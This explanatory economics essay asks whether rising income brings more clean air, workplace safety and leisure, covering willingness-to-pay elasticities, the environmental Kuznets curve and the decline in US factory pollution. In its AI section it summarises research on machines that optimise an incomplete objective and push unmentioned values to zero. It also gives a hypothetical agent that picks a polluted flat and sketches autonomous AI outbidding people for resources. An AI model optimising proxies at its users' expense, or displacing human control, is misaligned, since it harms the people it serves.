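# Does rising income protect goods that have no price? Human demand for clean air, safety and leisure, and what AI could change

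## How rising income could improve goods that have no price

An unpriced good, or amenity, is something people value that has no market price of its own, such as clean air, safety at work or free time. Because these goods are not sold by the unit, they barely show up in the figures that firms and governments usually use to judge an economy, such as profit or gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year). Yet in many countries that grew rich over the past 150 years, people ended up with more of all three.

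Emissions of the six principal air pollutants in the United States fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2025, according to *Air Quality*, a national summary by the Environmental Protection Agency. Over the same years, GDP rose by 349 percent. Americans also drove almost three times as many miles and used 46 percent more energy, so the drop in emissions did not come from reduced activity. Still, about 115 million people lived in counties where air pollution exceeded a federal standard in 2025.

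Work also became safer. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, reports in *Commonly Used Statistics* that about 38 American workers a day died on the job in 1970 and about 13 a day in 2011, while employment almost doubled. Most of that improvement came years ago. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) gives 5,070 deaths for 2024, or about 14 a day, and a death rate that has barely changed since 2015. People gained free time as well. A chart in Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half* shows that workers in today's rich countries worked 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and about half as many in recent years.

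### Why the improvement is a puzzle

A steel firm that pays nothing for its smoke has a reason to make more steel, even though this also makes more smoke. If such firms get better technology and more capital, one might expect economic growth to use up goods that have no price, such as clean air.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for machines. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are scarce, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The machine raises its objective as far as it can. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so the process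 would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four equally important attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split of five each gives a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, the machine can raise those two to about 7.1 each by letting the others fall to zero, which lowers the total to about 14. They also show that the damage has no limit when the neglected attributes can fall far enough and when, roughly, the measured ones cannot rise forever while the person stays at a given level of well-being.

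Putting the real goal into the objective does not always help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which the objective assigns a large reward to the real goal and a small one to a means of reaching it, yet the policy with the highest score stays at the means. In an economy, money is the obvious candidate for such a means.

The air may have become cleaner because buyers and voters keep changing what producers are rewarded for. Once enough of them will pay for clean air, or vote for it, a factory owner has to count smoke as a cost. This is a little like the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose for a machine that pursues an objective a person gave it. The machine can leave that person better off if the person regularly reviews the current state of things and replaces the objective.

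### The income effect and its two routes

The income-effect explanation adds a reason why people would revise the objective this way as they get richer. An income effect is the change in how much of a good people want when their income rises and prices stay the same. A household short of food may put up with a smoky street to be near a job, but once it has enough food and a car, it may care more about cleaner air on the street than about a second car.

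One way that demand for goods without a price can reach producers is through the market, in people's purchases, wages, and choices of job or home. Tenants can pay for clean air by renting a flat in a clean district, and richer tenants bid up the rent there. An employer offering dangerous work may have to pay more to fill its posts. Economists use this trade-off between pay and risk to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would give up for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Workers can also take part of a pay rise as shorter hours.

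The political route consists of votes, protest, lawsuits and regulation. It matters most for goods that people can only have together. A resident who paid a power station to fit a filter would bear the whole cost but get only a small fraction of the benefit, so each resident waits for the others to pay. A law can require the filter instead. *Freedom, Growth, and the Environment* (Barrett and Graddy, 1998) describes the widely held explanation for why pollution first rises and later falls as income per head grows: richer citizens demand a better environment, and the political system delivers it. Barrett and Graddy also tested whether political conditions have a separate effect, and found that greater civil and political freedom significantly improved environmental quality on a number of pollution measures, though not all.

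Official accounts credit these improvements to causes other than rising income. *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, from the US public health agency CDC, credits safer work to workers, unions, employers, government agencies and scientists. EPA attributes the halving of toxic air emissions between 2002 and 2023 largely to regulation and new technology. Neither account rules out an income effect, since regulation may be how richer people got the cleaner air and safer work they wanted. But a cheap new filter or a determined union could have produced the same improvement without any rise in income. A country growing both richer and cleaner is therefore weak evidence on its own that income caused the improvement, and it helps to measure people's demand for these goods directly.

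### Willingness to pay and its income elasticity

Willingness to pay is the most income a person could give up for a little more of a good without ending up worse off than before. The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by one percent.

This differs from the more familiar income elasticity of demand, which measures how the quantity bought grows with income. People can't each choose how much clean city air to buy. They all get the same amount, so income can change only how much they value a given improvement. Flores and Carson (1995), in *The Relationship Between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay*, give the example of a rich person who may want proportionately more loaves of bread than a poor one but not be willing to pay proportionately more for the same loaf.

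A standard model shows what the elasticity depends on. Let C be a person's consumption of ordinary market goods and E the amount of the unpriced good. Utility, the person's overall level of satisfaction, takes the constant-elasticity form

U = [a·C^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)·E^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on market goods and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily market goods can stand in for the unpriced one. With a large s, a holiday or a better television makes up for bad air quite well. With s close to zero, hardly anything does.

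Willingness to pay for one more unit of E is the extra utility from that unit divided by the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Differentiation gives (1−a)·E^(−1/s) for the unpriced good and a·C^(−1/s) for consumption, each multiplied by the same factor. The factor cancels, which leaves

willingness to pay per unit = ((1−a)/a)·(C/E)^(1/s)

If income rises while E stays constant, C rises by the same percentage, because the unpriced good costs nothing and all income goes into C. A one percent increase in C raises willingness to pay by 1/s percent, so the income elasticity of willingness to pay is 1/s.

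Suppose someone consumes $30,000 a year and would pay $100 a year for a certain small improvement in the local air. Let s be 1.7, so that 1/s is about 0.59. If consumption doubles and the air stays the same, willingness to pay grows by a factor of 2^0.59, to about $150, but falls from 0.33 to 0.25 percent of income. If s were 0.5, the same doubling would raise it to $400. If the amount of clean air halved while consumption doubled, C/E would quadruple, and even with s at 1.7 the person would pay about $226.

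An income elasticity of willingness to pay below one does not show that people regard clean air as a minor want. For a single unpriced good, Flores and Carson derive that this elasticity equals the ordinary income elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of substitution. A good with a demand elasticity of 1.5, a luxury in the textbook sense, therefore has a willingness-to-pay elasticity of 0.5 if the elasticity of substitution is 3. With several unpriced goods, they conclude that you cannot infer either elasticity from the other.

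### How large the effect is

The broadest estimate for nature comes from *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025). It draws on contingent valuation studies, in which researchers describe an environmental improvement and ask people what they would pay for it. Of 1,165 candidate studies, 396 reported usable figures for both average income and average willingness to pay, giving 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. The goods were ecosystem services, meaning benefits people get from nature, such as flood control, cleaner air or a forest to walk in.

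Drupp and colleagues regressed the logarithm of willingness to pay on the logarithm of income, controlling for each survey's method and the good it covered. They estimated an elasticity of 0.59, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72. In the constant-elasticity model, this implies that s is about 1.7, the value used in the example above.

They then used the elasticity to estimate how fast nature becomes more valuable relative to market goods. Between 1993 and 2016, world GDP per head grew by 1.82 percent a year, while their index of ecosystem services shrank by 1.01 percent a year. Multiplying the 2.83-point gap by 0.59 gives a rise in relative price of about 1.7 percent a year. This price is implied, since nobody trades these services. More than a third of the rise comes from the decline of nature. By these figures, people wanted ecosystem services more each year and got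 less of them, so a positive income elasticity is not enough to ensure that people get more of a good. The index is a crude, unweighted average of five series, including forest area and wildlife populations, but the two growth rates are so far apart that better weights would have to change the index a lot to close the gap.

US output per person grew about 2.7-fold between 1970 and 2025, according to EPA's figures for GDP and population. If the survey estimate of a 0.59 elasticity applies to American air, each American would pay about 1.8 times as much in 2025 as in 1970 for the same improvement. Everyone breathes the improved air at once, so the public value is the sum over all residents, and the population grew by 67 percent. The total value would therefore roughly triple. That is a strong push towards cleaner air, but whether it was strong enough to bring about a 78 percent cut in emissions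 depends on what the cuts cost, which valuation surveys don't measure.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Economists use surveys of this kind because they can value things that leave no trace in any market. The surveys can also show whether richer respondents state larger sums. But respondents usually do not have to hand over the money, so they may state more than they would actually pay. Drupp and colleagues also discuss Felix Schläpfer's argument that respondents anchor on the amounts in the question, which would make rich and poor answers too similar and the estimated elasticity too low. They know of no clear test of this argument. Flores and Carson point out that travel-cost studies, which infer a place's value from what visitors spend to reach it, also tend to give elasticities below one, so low elasticities are not peculiar to surveys.

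The meta-analysis compares surveys from different places and does not follow the same people as they get richer, so applying 0.59 to half a century of growth is an assumption, though a common one. The elasticity also varies widely. It is 0.82 in the European studies and 0.28 in the Asian ones. It is 0.67 in the poorest quarter of the sample and 1.91 in the richest, though the latter estimate has a standard error of 0.54. Without most of the controls, the overall figure drops to 0.38. For nature as a whole, about as much as this evidence supports is that the elasticity is positive and probably below one.

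Willingness to pay for a particular good may not even rise with income. Dupoux and Martinet (2022), in *Could the environment be a normal good for you*, point out that the constant-elasticity formula rules out a negative income effect by assumption, because 1/s is above zero whatever s is. They build a model without that restriction, in which people use the environment to meet different needs. In their example, bottled water can replace a clean river for drinking but not for swimming or fishing, and a richer person who does more of both has more use for a clean river. Depending on which need dominates, willingness to pay for the river may rise with income while people are very poor, fall once they can afford bottled water, and rise again when they take up recreation.

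The model shows that such a dip is possible, not that it is common, and Dupoux and Martinet cite only a few empirical studies that find one. In one of these, from Vietnam, richer households were willing to pay less for programmes to protect groundwater, apparently because they had tap water. The mechanism still matters because using the market route can weaken support for the other. A household that buys bottled water or an air purifier has less reason to vote for a clean river or clean air, so neighbours who can't afford these products lose its support.

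### Five conditions

Rising income brings more of an unpriced good only if a series of steps all work, and willingness to pay is just one of them. The historical cases differ mostly in which steps worked and which failed.

1. People have income. Growth that goes to somebody else does nothing for their willingness to pay.
2. They want the good, and go on wanting it as they get richer. Bottled water shows how this can fail.
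3. They can see how much of it they have. Smoke is visible, but a worker may breathe a slow poison for years without knowing.
4. They can turn the wish into a payment or into political pressure. That takes a choice of jobs or homes, or else a vote, a court or a union with some power.
5. Those who control production must respond. A fine that costs less than the filter changes nothing, and neither does a law that nobody enforces.

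### Three things "AI steers production" can mean

Artificial intelligence could disturb this chain at different points, depending on what it does. People use "AI steers production" to mean at least three arrangements.

AI may do the work, from running plants to keeping accounts, while people still own property, buy goods and vote. Most people live on wages, so they would need some other claim on what the machines produce. If they had one, cheaper production would make them richer, and the income effect would be at least as strong as before.

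AI systems called agents may buy, negotiate and take other actions on people's behalf. An agent chooses how to spend its user's money to meet the user's wants, so the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies almost unchanged. Someone who asks an agent for the cheapest flat within half an hour of work has mentioned only rent and distance. The agent will accept a flat beside a motorway to save ten dollars a month, though a person viewing it would have noticed the fumes. Whether agents can learn to consider what their users forgot to mention depends partly on the technology and partly on who designs and pays for them.

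Autonomous AI systems, which control resources and decide for themselves how to use them, may also hold income and spend it on their own ends. The human share of spending then becomes important to track. This is the fraction of an economy's output directed by what humans want as buyers, owners or voters. It is central to the argument about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on them. Suppose output grows tenfold while the human share falls from 100 percent to 10 percent and the number of people stays the same. Humans then spend the same amount as before, so their willingness to pay for clean air is unchanged. AI systems, which do not need clean air to breathe, direct the other 90 percent of output and can outbid people for land, water and permission to emit.

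## Income and pollution across countries: the environmental Kuznets curve

If richer people want cleaner air and can get it, pollution should start to fall once a country becomes rich enough. Since the early 1990s, economists have looked for this pattern, which they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Pollution first rises with income per person and then falls, so a plot of pollution against income looks like an upside-down U. The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that income inequality follows a similar path as countries develop.

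The World Bank's *World Development Report 1992* popularized the idea. That year the economist Wilfred Beckerman argued that becoming rich was the best, and probably the only, way for most countries to get a decent environment. A correlation is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because income and pollution can move together for several reasons, and only some of them involve what people want.

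### What Grossman and Krueger measured

In a 1991 paper, the Princeton economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger examined how a free trade agreement the United States was negotiating with Mexico and Canada might affect pollution. They used readings from the Global Environment Monitoring System (GEMS), a network of monitoring stations around the world. Stern (2003) reports in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* that their sulphur dioxide data covered up to 52 cities in up to 32 countries, with readings from 1977, 1982 and 1988.

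For each pollutant they fitted an equation of this kind:

pollution at a site = b₁·Y + b₂·Y² + b₃·Y³ + other factors

Y is GDP per person. The other factors included features of the site, a time trend and how much the country traded. Because the equation includes the cube of income, its curve can bend twice, so it doesn't force an upside-down U onto the data. Sulphur dioxide and smoke began to fall once income reached roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per person. Suspended particles seemed to fall as income rose, even in poor countries.

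Their 1995 paper extended the method to 14 measures of air and water quality, including oxygen, faecal bacteria and heavy metals in rivers. Twelve of the 14 fitted the curve, and most began to improve before income reached $8,000 a head. In a study for the World Bank, Shafik and Bandyopadhyay found turning points of $3,000 to $4,000 for local air pollutants, but river quality tended to worsen as income rose, and household waste and carbon dioxide per person tended to increase. Deforestation had no relation to income. So even the early evidence supported the curve mainly for local air pollution.

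Grossman and Krueger thought demand was behind the pattern. They suggested that people in richer countries insist on better living conditions, and that governments respond with stricter standards and better enforcement. But this was a guess, because their equation relates pollution to income without measuring what citizens wanted or what the law required. They also warned that "there is no reason to believe the process is an automatic one". Torras and Boyce (1998) quote this line in *Income, inequality, and pollution* against those who treated growth as a cure for pollution.

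### Scale, composition and technique

Grossman also proposed a way to split a change in emissions into parts. Total emissions are

emissions = Y × (s₁·e₁ + s₂·e₂ + ...)

where Y is now total output, s₁ is the first industry's share of output, e₁ is its emissions per unit of output, and so on through all the industries. The scale effect is what happens when Y grows and nothing else changes: twice the output means twice the smoke. The composition effect comes from changes in the shares. A country that moves from steel to software emits less per dollar, though its remaining steel mills are as dirty as ever. The technique effect is a fall in emissions per unit of the same product, for instance because the mills fit filters or burn cleaner coal.

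A country can get a favourable composition effect even if nobody wants clean air. Richer people may spend more on services, or the country may import steel instead of making it, which moves the pollution abroad. Today's poorest countries could not move their pollution this way, since they would have no poorer country to import from. Torras and Boyce also point out that a change in industry shares cannot fully offset the scale effect unless the dirty industries shrink in absolute terms.

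In practice, changes in technique have mattered more than changes in the mix of industries. Stern reports a study by Sander de Bruyn of sulphur emissions in West Germany and the Netherlands between 1980 and 1990, when both economies grew by more than a quarter. Shifts between industries lowered emissions by 4.5 percent in West Germany and raised them by 5.7 percent in the Netherlands. In the two countries, better energy efficiency cut emissions by 15 to 20 percent, and fuel switching and emissions-control technology together cut them by 55 to 60 percent. Stern's own estimates for 64 countries from 1973 to 1990 show a smaller effect from technical change. Sulphur emissions grew by 28 percent, and would have grown by 54 percent without it.

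One would expect this pattern if voters had demanded filters and got them, but also if filters had become cheap.

### Why demand and pollution can part company

McConnell (1997), in *Income and the demand for environmental quality*, showed that a positive income elasticity of demand for environmental quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for the curve. As people get richer, pollution can rise even if they increasingly want a cleaner environment, and it can fall even if they value cleaning up less.

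Suppose, for example, that a town produces 10 tonnes of smoke and removes 2. The cost of removing another tonne rises in proportion to the amount already removed, and the town stops when that cost reaches what residents will pay. If income doubles and smoke doubles with it, the town produces 20 tonnes. The survey elasticity of 0.59 implies that residents will then pay about 1.5 times as much per tonne removed, so the town removes 3 tonnes. The remaining smoke rises from 8 tonnes to 17, even though residents are willing to pay more for clean air.

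Or suppose income doubles and residents come to value clean air 10 percent less, but a new filter cuts the cost of cleaning by 90 percent. The town then removes 18 of its 20 tonnes of pollution, leaving 2, so the air gets much cleaner even though demand for clean air fell.

Khanna and Plassmann (2004), in *The demand for environmental quality and the environmental Kuznets Curve hypothesis*, distinguish two income elasticities. The structural elasticity is the ordinary income elasticity of demand, with relative prices held fixed. The equilibrium elasticity measures how pollution changes with income when prices and costs change as well. The curve shows only the equilibrium elasticity, and Khanna and Plassmann complain that even specialists confuse the two.

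They also cite the economist Lieb's later generalisation of McConnell's work, in which a positive structural elasticity is necessary after all, though still not sufficient. So theorists agree that demand for a cleaner environment that grows with income is not enough on its own to reduce pollution, but disagree about whether pollution could fall without it.

### A curve that comes from cheaper cleaning

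Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, get the whole upside-down U out of the technology of cleaning up. Their simplest model has one person with resources M, who spends C on consumption and E on environmental effort:

C + E = M

Each unit of consumption causes one unit of pollution, and effort removes some of it:

P = C − C^a·E^b

The person likes consumption and dislikes pollution:

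U = C − P

This person would give up one unit of consumption to remove one unit of pollution, whether rich or poor. The income elasticity of willingness to pay is therefore zero, so the model lacks the income effect that the survey studies measure.

Putting the pollution equation into the utility function leaves U = C^a·E^b. The best the person can do is to split the budget in fixed proportions, C = aM/(a+b) and E = bM/(a+b). Putting these back into the pollution equation gives the optimal amount of pollution at each income:

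P*(M) = (a/(a+b))·M − (a/(a+b))^a·(b/(a+b))^b·M^(a+b)

The result depends on a + b. If a + b equals one, doubling both the pollution and the effort doubles the amount removed, and pollution stays a fixed share of income. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, for example, pollution is about 16 percent of income at every income level. If a + b is greater than one, cleaning has increasing returns, meaning that doubling both more than doubles the amount removed. The second term then grows faster than the first and eventually overtakes it.

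Take a = b = 0.6. Half the budget goes to consumption and half to cleaning, and the formula becomes

P* = M/2 − (M/2)^1.2

Pollution peaks where its slope is zero, at (M/2)^0.2 = 1/1.2. That gives M/2 = 0.402, or an income of about 0.80. Pollution falls to zero at M/2 = 1, or an income of 2.

| Income M | Pollution before cleaning | Removed | Left over | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.055 | 72% |
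| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 83% |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.542 | 0.058 | 90% |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.765 | 0.035 | 96% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 100% |

The person spends half of their income on cleaning at every income level, so getting richer does not make them keener on clean air. But half of a larger income buys more cleaning per unit of dirt.

Andreoni and Levinson illustrate increasing returns with a dusty floor. If thick dust can be swept as quickly as thin dust, someone who sweeps for twice as long, where the dust is twice as thick, removes four times as much. As evidence, they cite a 1978 EPA study of power station boilers, in which removing 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt hour at a 25-megawatt boiler and 0.8 cents at a 1,000-megawatt one. Richer countries tend to have bigger plants. A 1 percent higher GDP per head is associated with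 oil-fired power stations that are about 0.64 percent larger and refineries that are about 0.40 percent larger. Across American states and industries from 1977 to 1994, larger industries also spent proportionally less on pollution control.

Good evidence shows that cleaning is cheaper at large plants. It is less clear that this explains differences between countries, because a poor country can build a large power station too, and many boilers big enough for a cheap scrubber went without one for years because nobody required it.

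Demand still matters in the model, because people who did not mind pollution would spend nothing on removing it. But the model does not depend on willingness to pay rising with income. When Andreoni and Levinson add more people, each of whom ignores the harm to the others, the curve keeps its shape but pollution is too high at every income. So they reject the idea that growth alone will solve the problem.

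### The statistical trouble

Stern doubts that there is much of a curve to explain. Estimated turning points for sulphur, in 1990 dollars, range from about $3,100 a head to more than $100,000, depending on the data. Studies that rely mostly on the rich countries of the OECD put the turning point for emissions at around $8,000 to $10,000. Stern and Michael Common got the figure above $100,000 from data on more than 70 countries between 1960 and 1990, including many more poor countries than the OECD-based studies. No country was anywhere near that income, so emissions rose with income across the whole range of their data.

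Estimates of the turning point differ partly because studies measure different things. Grossman and Krueger used concentrations, the amount of a pollutant in the air at a monitor. Other studies use emissions, the amount a country releases. As a country develops, industry and people first crowd into a few cities and later spread out, so the air in city centres can improve while national emissions are still growing. Turning points for emissions therefore tend to come at higher incomes.

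Stern's more basic objection is that income and emissions both drift over time, and two drifting series can look closely related when they are not. Economists test for this by checking whether the series keep returning to a stable relationship, which they call cointegration. Few studies of the curve had reported such a test. When Roger Perman and Stern ran one on sulphur emissions, they found a stable relationship in about half of the individual countries, and in many of those pollution fell first and rose later, the opposite of the predicted curve. They also strongly rejected the hypothesis that all countries share a single curve. Omitted variables are another problem. If income were the real cause, samples of rich and poor countries should give roughly the same curve, but they give different ones.

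Stern's alternative to the curve is that, in every country, each percent of income growth raises emissions by less than one percent, while cleaner technology lowers them over time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each percent of growth adds 0.8 percent to emissions and technology cuts them by 3 percent a year. Emissions would then fall by 1.4 percent a year in a rich country growing by 2 percent a year, and rise by 2.6 percent a year in a middle-income country growing by 7 percent. A chart of the two countries would seem to show a turning point in income, but their emissions move in different directions only because they grow at different rates.

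This would count against the simplest version of the income effect, in which each country cleans up when its own people become rich enough. Income could still matter in another way, because demand in rich countries may have paid for the development of new technology. Leaded petrol fits this explanation. Hilton and Levinson, whose study Stern describes, found no sign of the curve before 1983. By 1992 the lead content of a gallon of petrol was lower in richer countries, but many poor and middle-income countries also had low-lead petrol by then. If rich countries' regulations created the market for unleaded fuel, other countries got cleaner air partly as a by-product of the income effect in rich countries. Cross-country data can't show whether this happened.

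### Rich and poor neighbourhoods in one country

Comparing places within one country removes some of these difficulties, since the places share national laws and access to the same technology. Plassmann and Khanna (2006) argue that local data better capture demand for environmental quality, because data from many countries combine people with different preferences. In their 2004 paper, they compared the 1990 median household income of American census tracts, which are small neighbourhoods, with readings from nearby air monitors. They controlled for population density, unemployment, race, education, manufacturing jobs and several other factors.

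They expected the result to depend on how easily people can live away from the pollution they cause. A household can use electricity from a power station 100 miles away, but it is much harder to keep its car's exhaust away from where it lives.

That is roughly what they found. Sulphur dioxide pollution rose with income up to $8,653 and fell above that level. Coarse particle (PM10) pollution followed the same pattern, with a turning point of $11,412. Both turning points were far below the median income of about $25,000. Much of this pollution comes from power stations and smelters. They found no reliable relationship with income for carbon monoxide and ozone, which come largely from traffic. Nitrogen oxides, also from traffic, increased with income above $30,000. Their coefficients imply that at an income of $50,000, one percent more neighbourhood income was associated with about 0.5 percent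 less particle pollution and about 0.36 percent more nitrogen oxides.

For particles and sulphur dioxide, this is decent evidence that richer people get cleaner air even when national technology and law are the same for everyone. But it is not much evidence that they make the air cleaner. A family that moves away from a smelter gets cleaner air without reducing the smoke, which the next residents breathe instead. A smelter also makes nearby land cheap, which attracts poorer residents, so some of the correlation may come from pollution lowering an area's average income. Traffic fumes are hard to escape by moving, and in 1990 even rich Americans were not exposed to less of them than others. Khanna and Plassmann concluded that these pollutants needed policies such as energy taxes and fuel economy standards, because consumers were unlikely to cut them voluntarily.

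Political participation seems to have mattered too. Among neighbourhoods with the same income, those in counties where more adults were registered to vote had lower levels of ozone, nitrogen oxides and particles, but higher levels of carbon monoxide.

### Who has the power to object

Torras and Boyce emphasise political power. Some people gain from a polluting activity, as owners or as buyers of cheaper goods, and others are harmed by it. In their model, policy maximises the sum of everyone's net benefits, weighted by each person's power. Suppose a factory's smoke earns its owner $50,000 and costs each of 100 neighbours $1,000. The neighbours lose $100,000 in total, so a community that weighted everyone equally would stop the smoke. If the owner has three times the power of each neighbour, the gain counts as $150,000 against $100,000, and the smoke continues even though the neighbours' willingness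 to pay is the same.

To test this, they took the GEMS data for 1977 to 1991 and added three rough measures of how evenly power is distributed in a country. These were adult literacy, a 12-point score for political rights and civil liberties, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from zero (everyone has the same income) to one (one person has all the income). They estimated separate effects for countries with incomes above and below $5,000 a head.

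In the poorer countries, one extra point for rights was associated with 5.2 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air (the average reading was about 33), 6.2 micrograms less smoke and 16.7 micrograms less of the heavy particles. Higher literacy was also associated with less sulphur dioxide and fewer heavy particles. The effects of rights were generally weaker in the richer countries, except for smoke.

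The results for income inequality were mixed. In poorer countries, a Gini coefficient 0.1 higher was associated with about 11 micrograms more sulphur dioxide per cubic metre and about 11 more of smoke, as Torras and Boyce expected. But it was also associated with about 51 micrograms less of heavy particles. In richer countries, more inequality was associated with less sulphur dioxide. Torras and Boyce put little trust in the inequality figures, and it would be hard to draw conclusions from them.

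Once the equation included these variables, income no longer had a statistically significant effect on smoke or heavy particles. It still had one on sulphur dioxide, which peaked at an income of $3,360 a head instead of $3,890.

That could mean that income never mattered much for smoke, and that literate citizens with rights cleaned it up. It could also mean that income works partly through literacy and rights, since richer countries can afford more schools and growth may help people win rights. In that case, holding literacy and rights constant hides part of income's effect. The result fits the fourth of the five conditions from earlier, that people can turn a wish into pressure, and so do Barrett and Graddy's results on freedom. The estimates are less certain than the t-statistics suggest. Torras and Boyce had 1,188 readings for sulphur dioxide, but only one literacy rate and one rights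 score for each country, so they were comparing a few dozen countries at most.

In the estimates, sulphur dioxide fell as income grew, then started to rise again at incomes of around $14,000 to $15,000 a head. Smoke did the same at around $10,500 when the power variables were left out. Similar upturns appear for eight of the 12 pollutants that fitted Grossman and Krueger's curve. These upturns may be real, but a cubic equation bends easily at the ends of the income range, where there are data from few countries, and American sulphur emissions did not follow this pattern.

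### Where the curve stands for local air

Satellites have since let researchers study places without pollution monitors. *Unfolding the Greener Path* (dos Santos, Morales and colleagues, 2025) combined satellite measurements of haze with 2010 income figures for regions within countries worldwide. It found a robust upside-down U, though its strength varied a good deal between cleaner and dirtier places. The global coverage answers the old complaint that the curve was an accident of which cities and countries the early studies sampled. Stern's main objection remains, because comparing regions using income from a single year can't show that any of them will follow the curve as it gets richer. Satellite measurements of haze also include desert dust, which regulation can't remove however much people want clean air.

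Results within a single country are weaker. *Is the Environmental Kuznets Curve Still Relevant in the Modern Context?* (2025) tested several pollutants against several social and economic variables in 151 Chinese cities. Only nitrogen dioxide, fine particles and the overall air quality index had a significant relationship of the expected kind, each with just one of the variables.

For local air pollutants, the curve still roughly describes concentrations. Middle-income places often have the dirtiest air, and rich places usually have cleaner air. The curve describes national emissions much less well, and no single turning point applies to all countries or pollutants. It is also weak evidence for the income effect. Rising demand would produce this curve if governments responded to it, but cheaper pollution control, the spread of new technology and a shift of power towards the people who breathe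 the smoke could each produce something similar. Telling these explanations apart takes data on individual plants and the rules they faced.

The air can still be unsafe in countries on the falling side of the curve. *Global Air Pollution Exposure and Poverty* reports that 7.3 billion people live with fine-particle pollution above the safe limit in the World Health Organization's 2021 guidelines. About 80 percent of them live in low- and middle-income countries, which is close to those countries' share of the world's population. Most people in rich countries also live with pollution above the limit.

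## Why American factories became cleaner

American factories are useful for studying why pollution falls, because the government has long recorded what individual plants make and what they emit. Between 1990 and 2008, their emissions of the most common air pollutants fell by 60 percent while their output grew by about a third. *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2015) combines the two sets of records to work out how much of the fall came from regulation and how much from higher productivity or foreign competition.

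### The same products, made with less pollution

Shapiro and Walker started with the usual split into scale, composition and technique, but applied it to 1,440 products, where earlier studies had used a few hundred industries. Steel mills account for 24 of these products, from wire to cold-rolled sheet. For each product, they calculated emissions per dollar of output in 1990. They could then estimate what factories would have emitted in 2008 if they had made more of the same products in the same way, and what they would have emitted if the mix of products had also changed but the production methods had not.

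Emissions in 2008, with 1990 = 100:

| Pollutant | 1990 products and methods | 2008 products, 1990 methods | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 132 | 118 | 34 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 132 | 120 | 49 |
| Coarse particles (PM10) | 132 | 113 | 22 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 132 | 113 | 24 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 132 | 96 | 35 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 132 | 136 | 31 |

Growth alone would have raised nitrogen oxide emissions to 132, and the change in products would have lowered that to 120. Emissions actually fell to 49, so emissions per unit of the same product fell by 59 percent. Shapiro and Walker conclude that the mix of products explains very little. That is fair for most of the pollutants but too strong for sulphur dioxide, where the change in products accounted for more than a third of the gap between 132 and 35.

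### Inferring a tax that nobody charged

Emissions per unit of product could have fallen because regulators required filters. Rising productivity could also explain the drop, since more productive plants emit less per dollar of output. Or imports might have driven the dirtiest plants out of business.

To separate these causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which every firm pays a tax on each ton it emits. This hypothetical tax stands in for hundreds of overlapping permits, technology standards and trading schemes. They set its rate at the level that would have made firms behave as they actually did.

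A firm in the model divides its workers between production and cleaning up. Let L be the number of workers, φ what each can produce, and x the share who clean up:

output = (1 − x)·φ·L

pollution = (1 − x)^(1/α)·φ·L

Dividing pollution by output gives

pollution per unit of output = (1 − x)^((1−α)/α)

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the more pollution a firm can remove by moving a few workers.

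Shapiro and Walker estimated α using a rule in the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The rule requires plants to install pollution controls if their county violates a federal air standard. When counties newly came under the rule in the early 1990s, their polluting industries spent more on cleaning up and emitted less per unit of output. Comparing the two changes gives an α of about 0.011, which makes the exponent about 90. By this estimate, cleaning up was cheap, since a firm could cut its pollution per unit by about 60 percent by moving one percent of its production workers to the task.

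In the model, α is also the share of a firm's costs that goes on the pollution tax. If costs stay the same and emissions halve, the tax per ton must have doubled, or the firm would be spending a smaller share on it. The full formula is

change in tax = (change in number of firms entering × change in wages) / change in emissions

where each change is a ratio of the later value to the earlier one. By this measure, the tax on nitrogen oxides roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008, and the taxes on most other pollutants rose by between 100 and 250 percent.

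The actual rules became stricter over the same years. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required large emitters of nitrogen oxides in smoggy areas to install controls by 1995. Los Angeles began an emissions trading scheme in 1993, and eastern states joined a larger one in 2003. Stricter rules apply in counties that violate the federal ozone standard, and the number of these counties almost doubled between 2003 and 2004.

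Still, if something outside the model lowers emissions, the formula counts it as a higher tax. Shapiro and Walker therefore tested the formula on the 2003 scheme, which capped nitrogen oxides from power stations and large factories. In the affected industries and states, the implied tax rose to about 3.3 times what it would otherwise have been, with no sign of a rise beforehand. The implied tax on carbon dioxide, which factories could mostly emit freely, fell by about 4 percent over the whole period.

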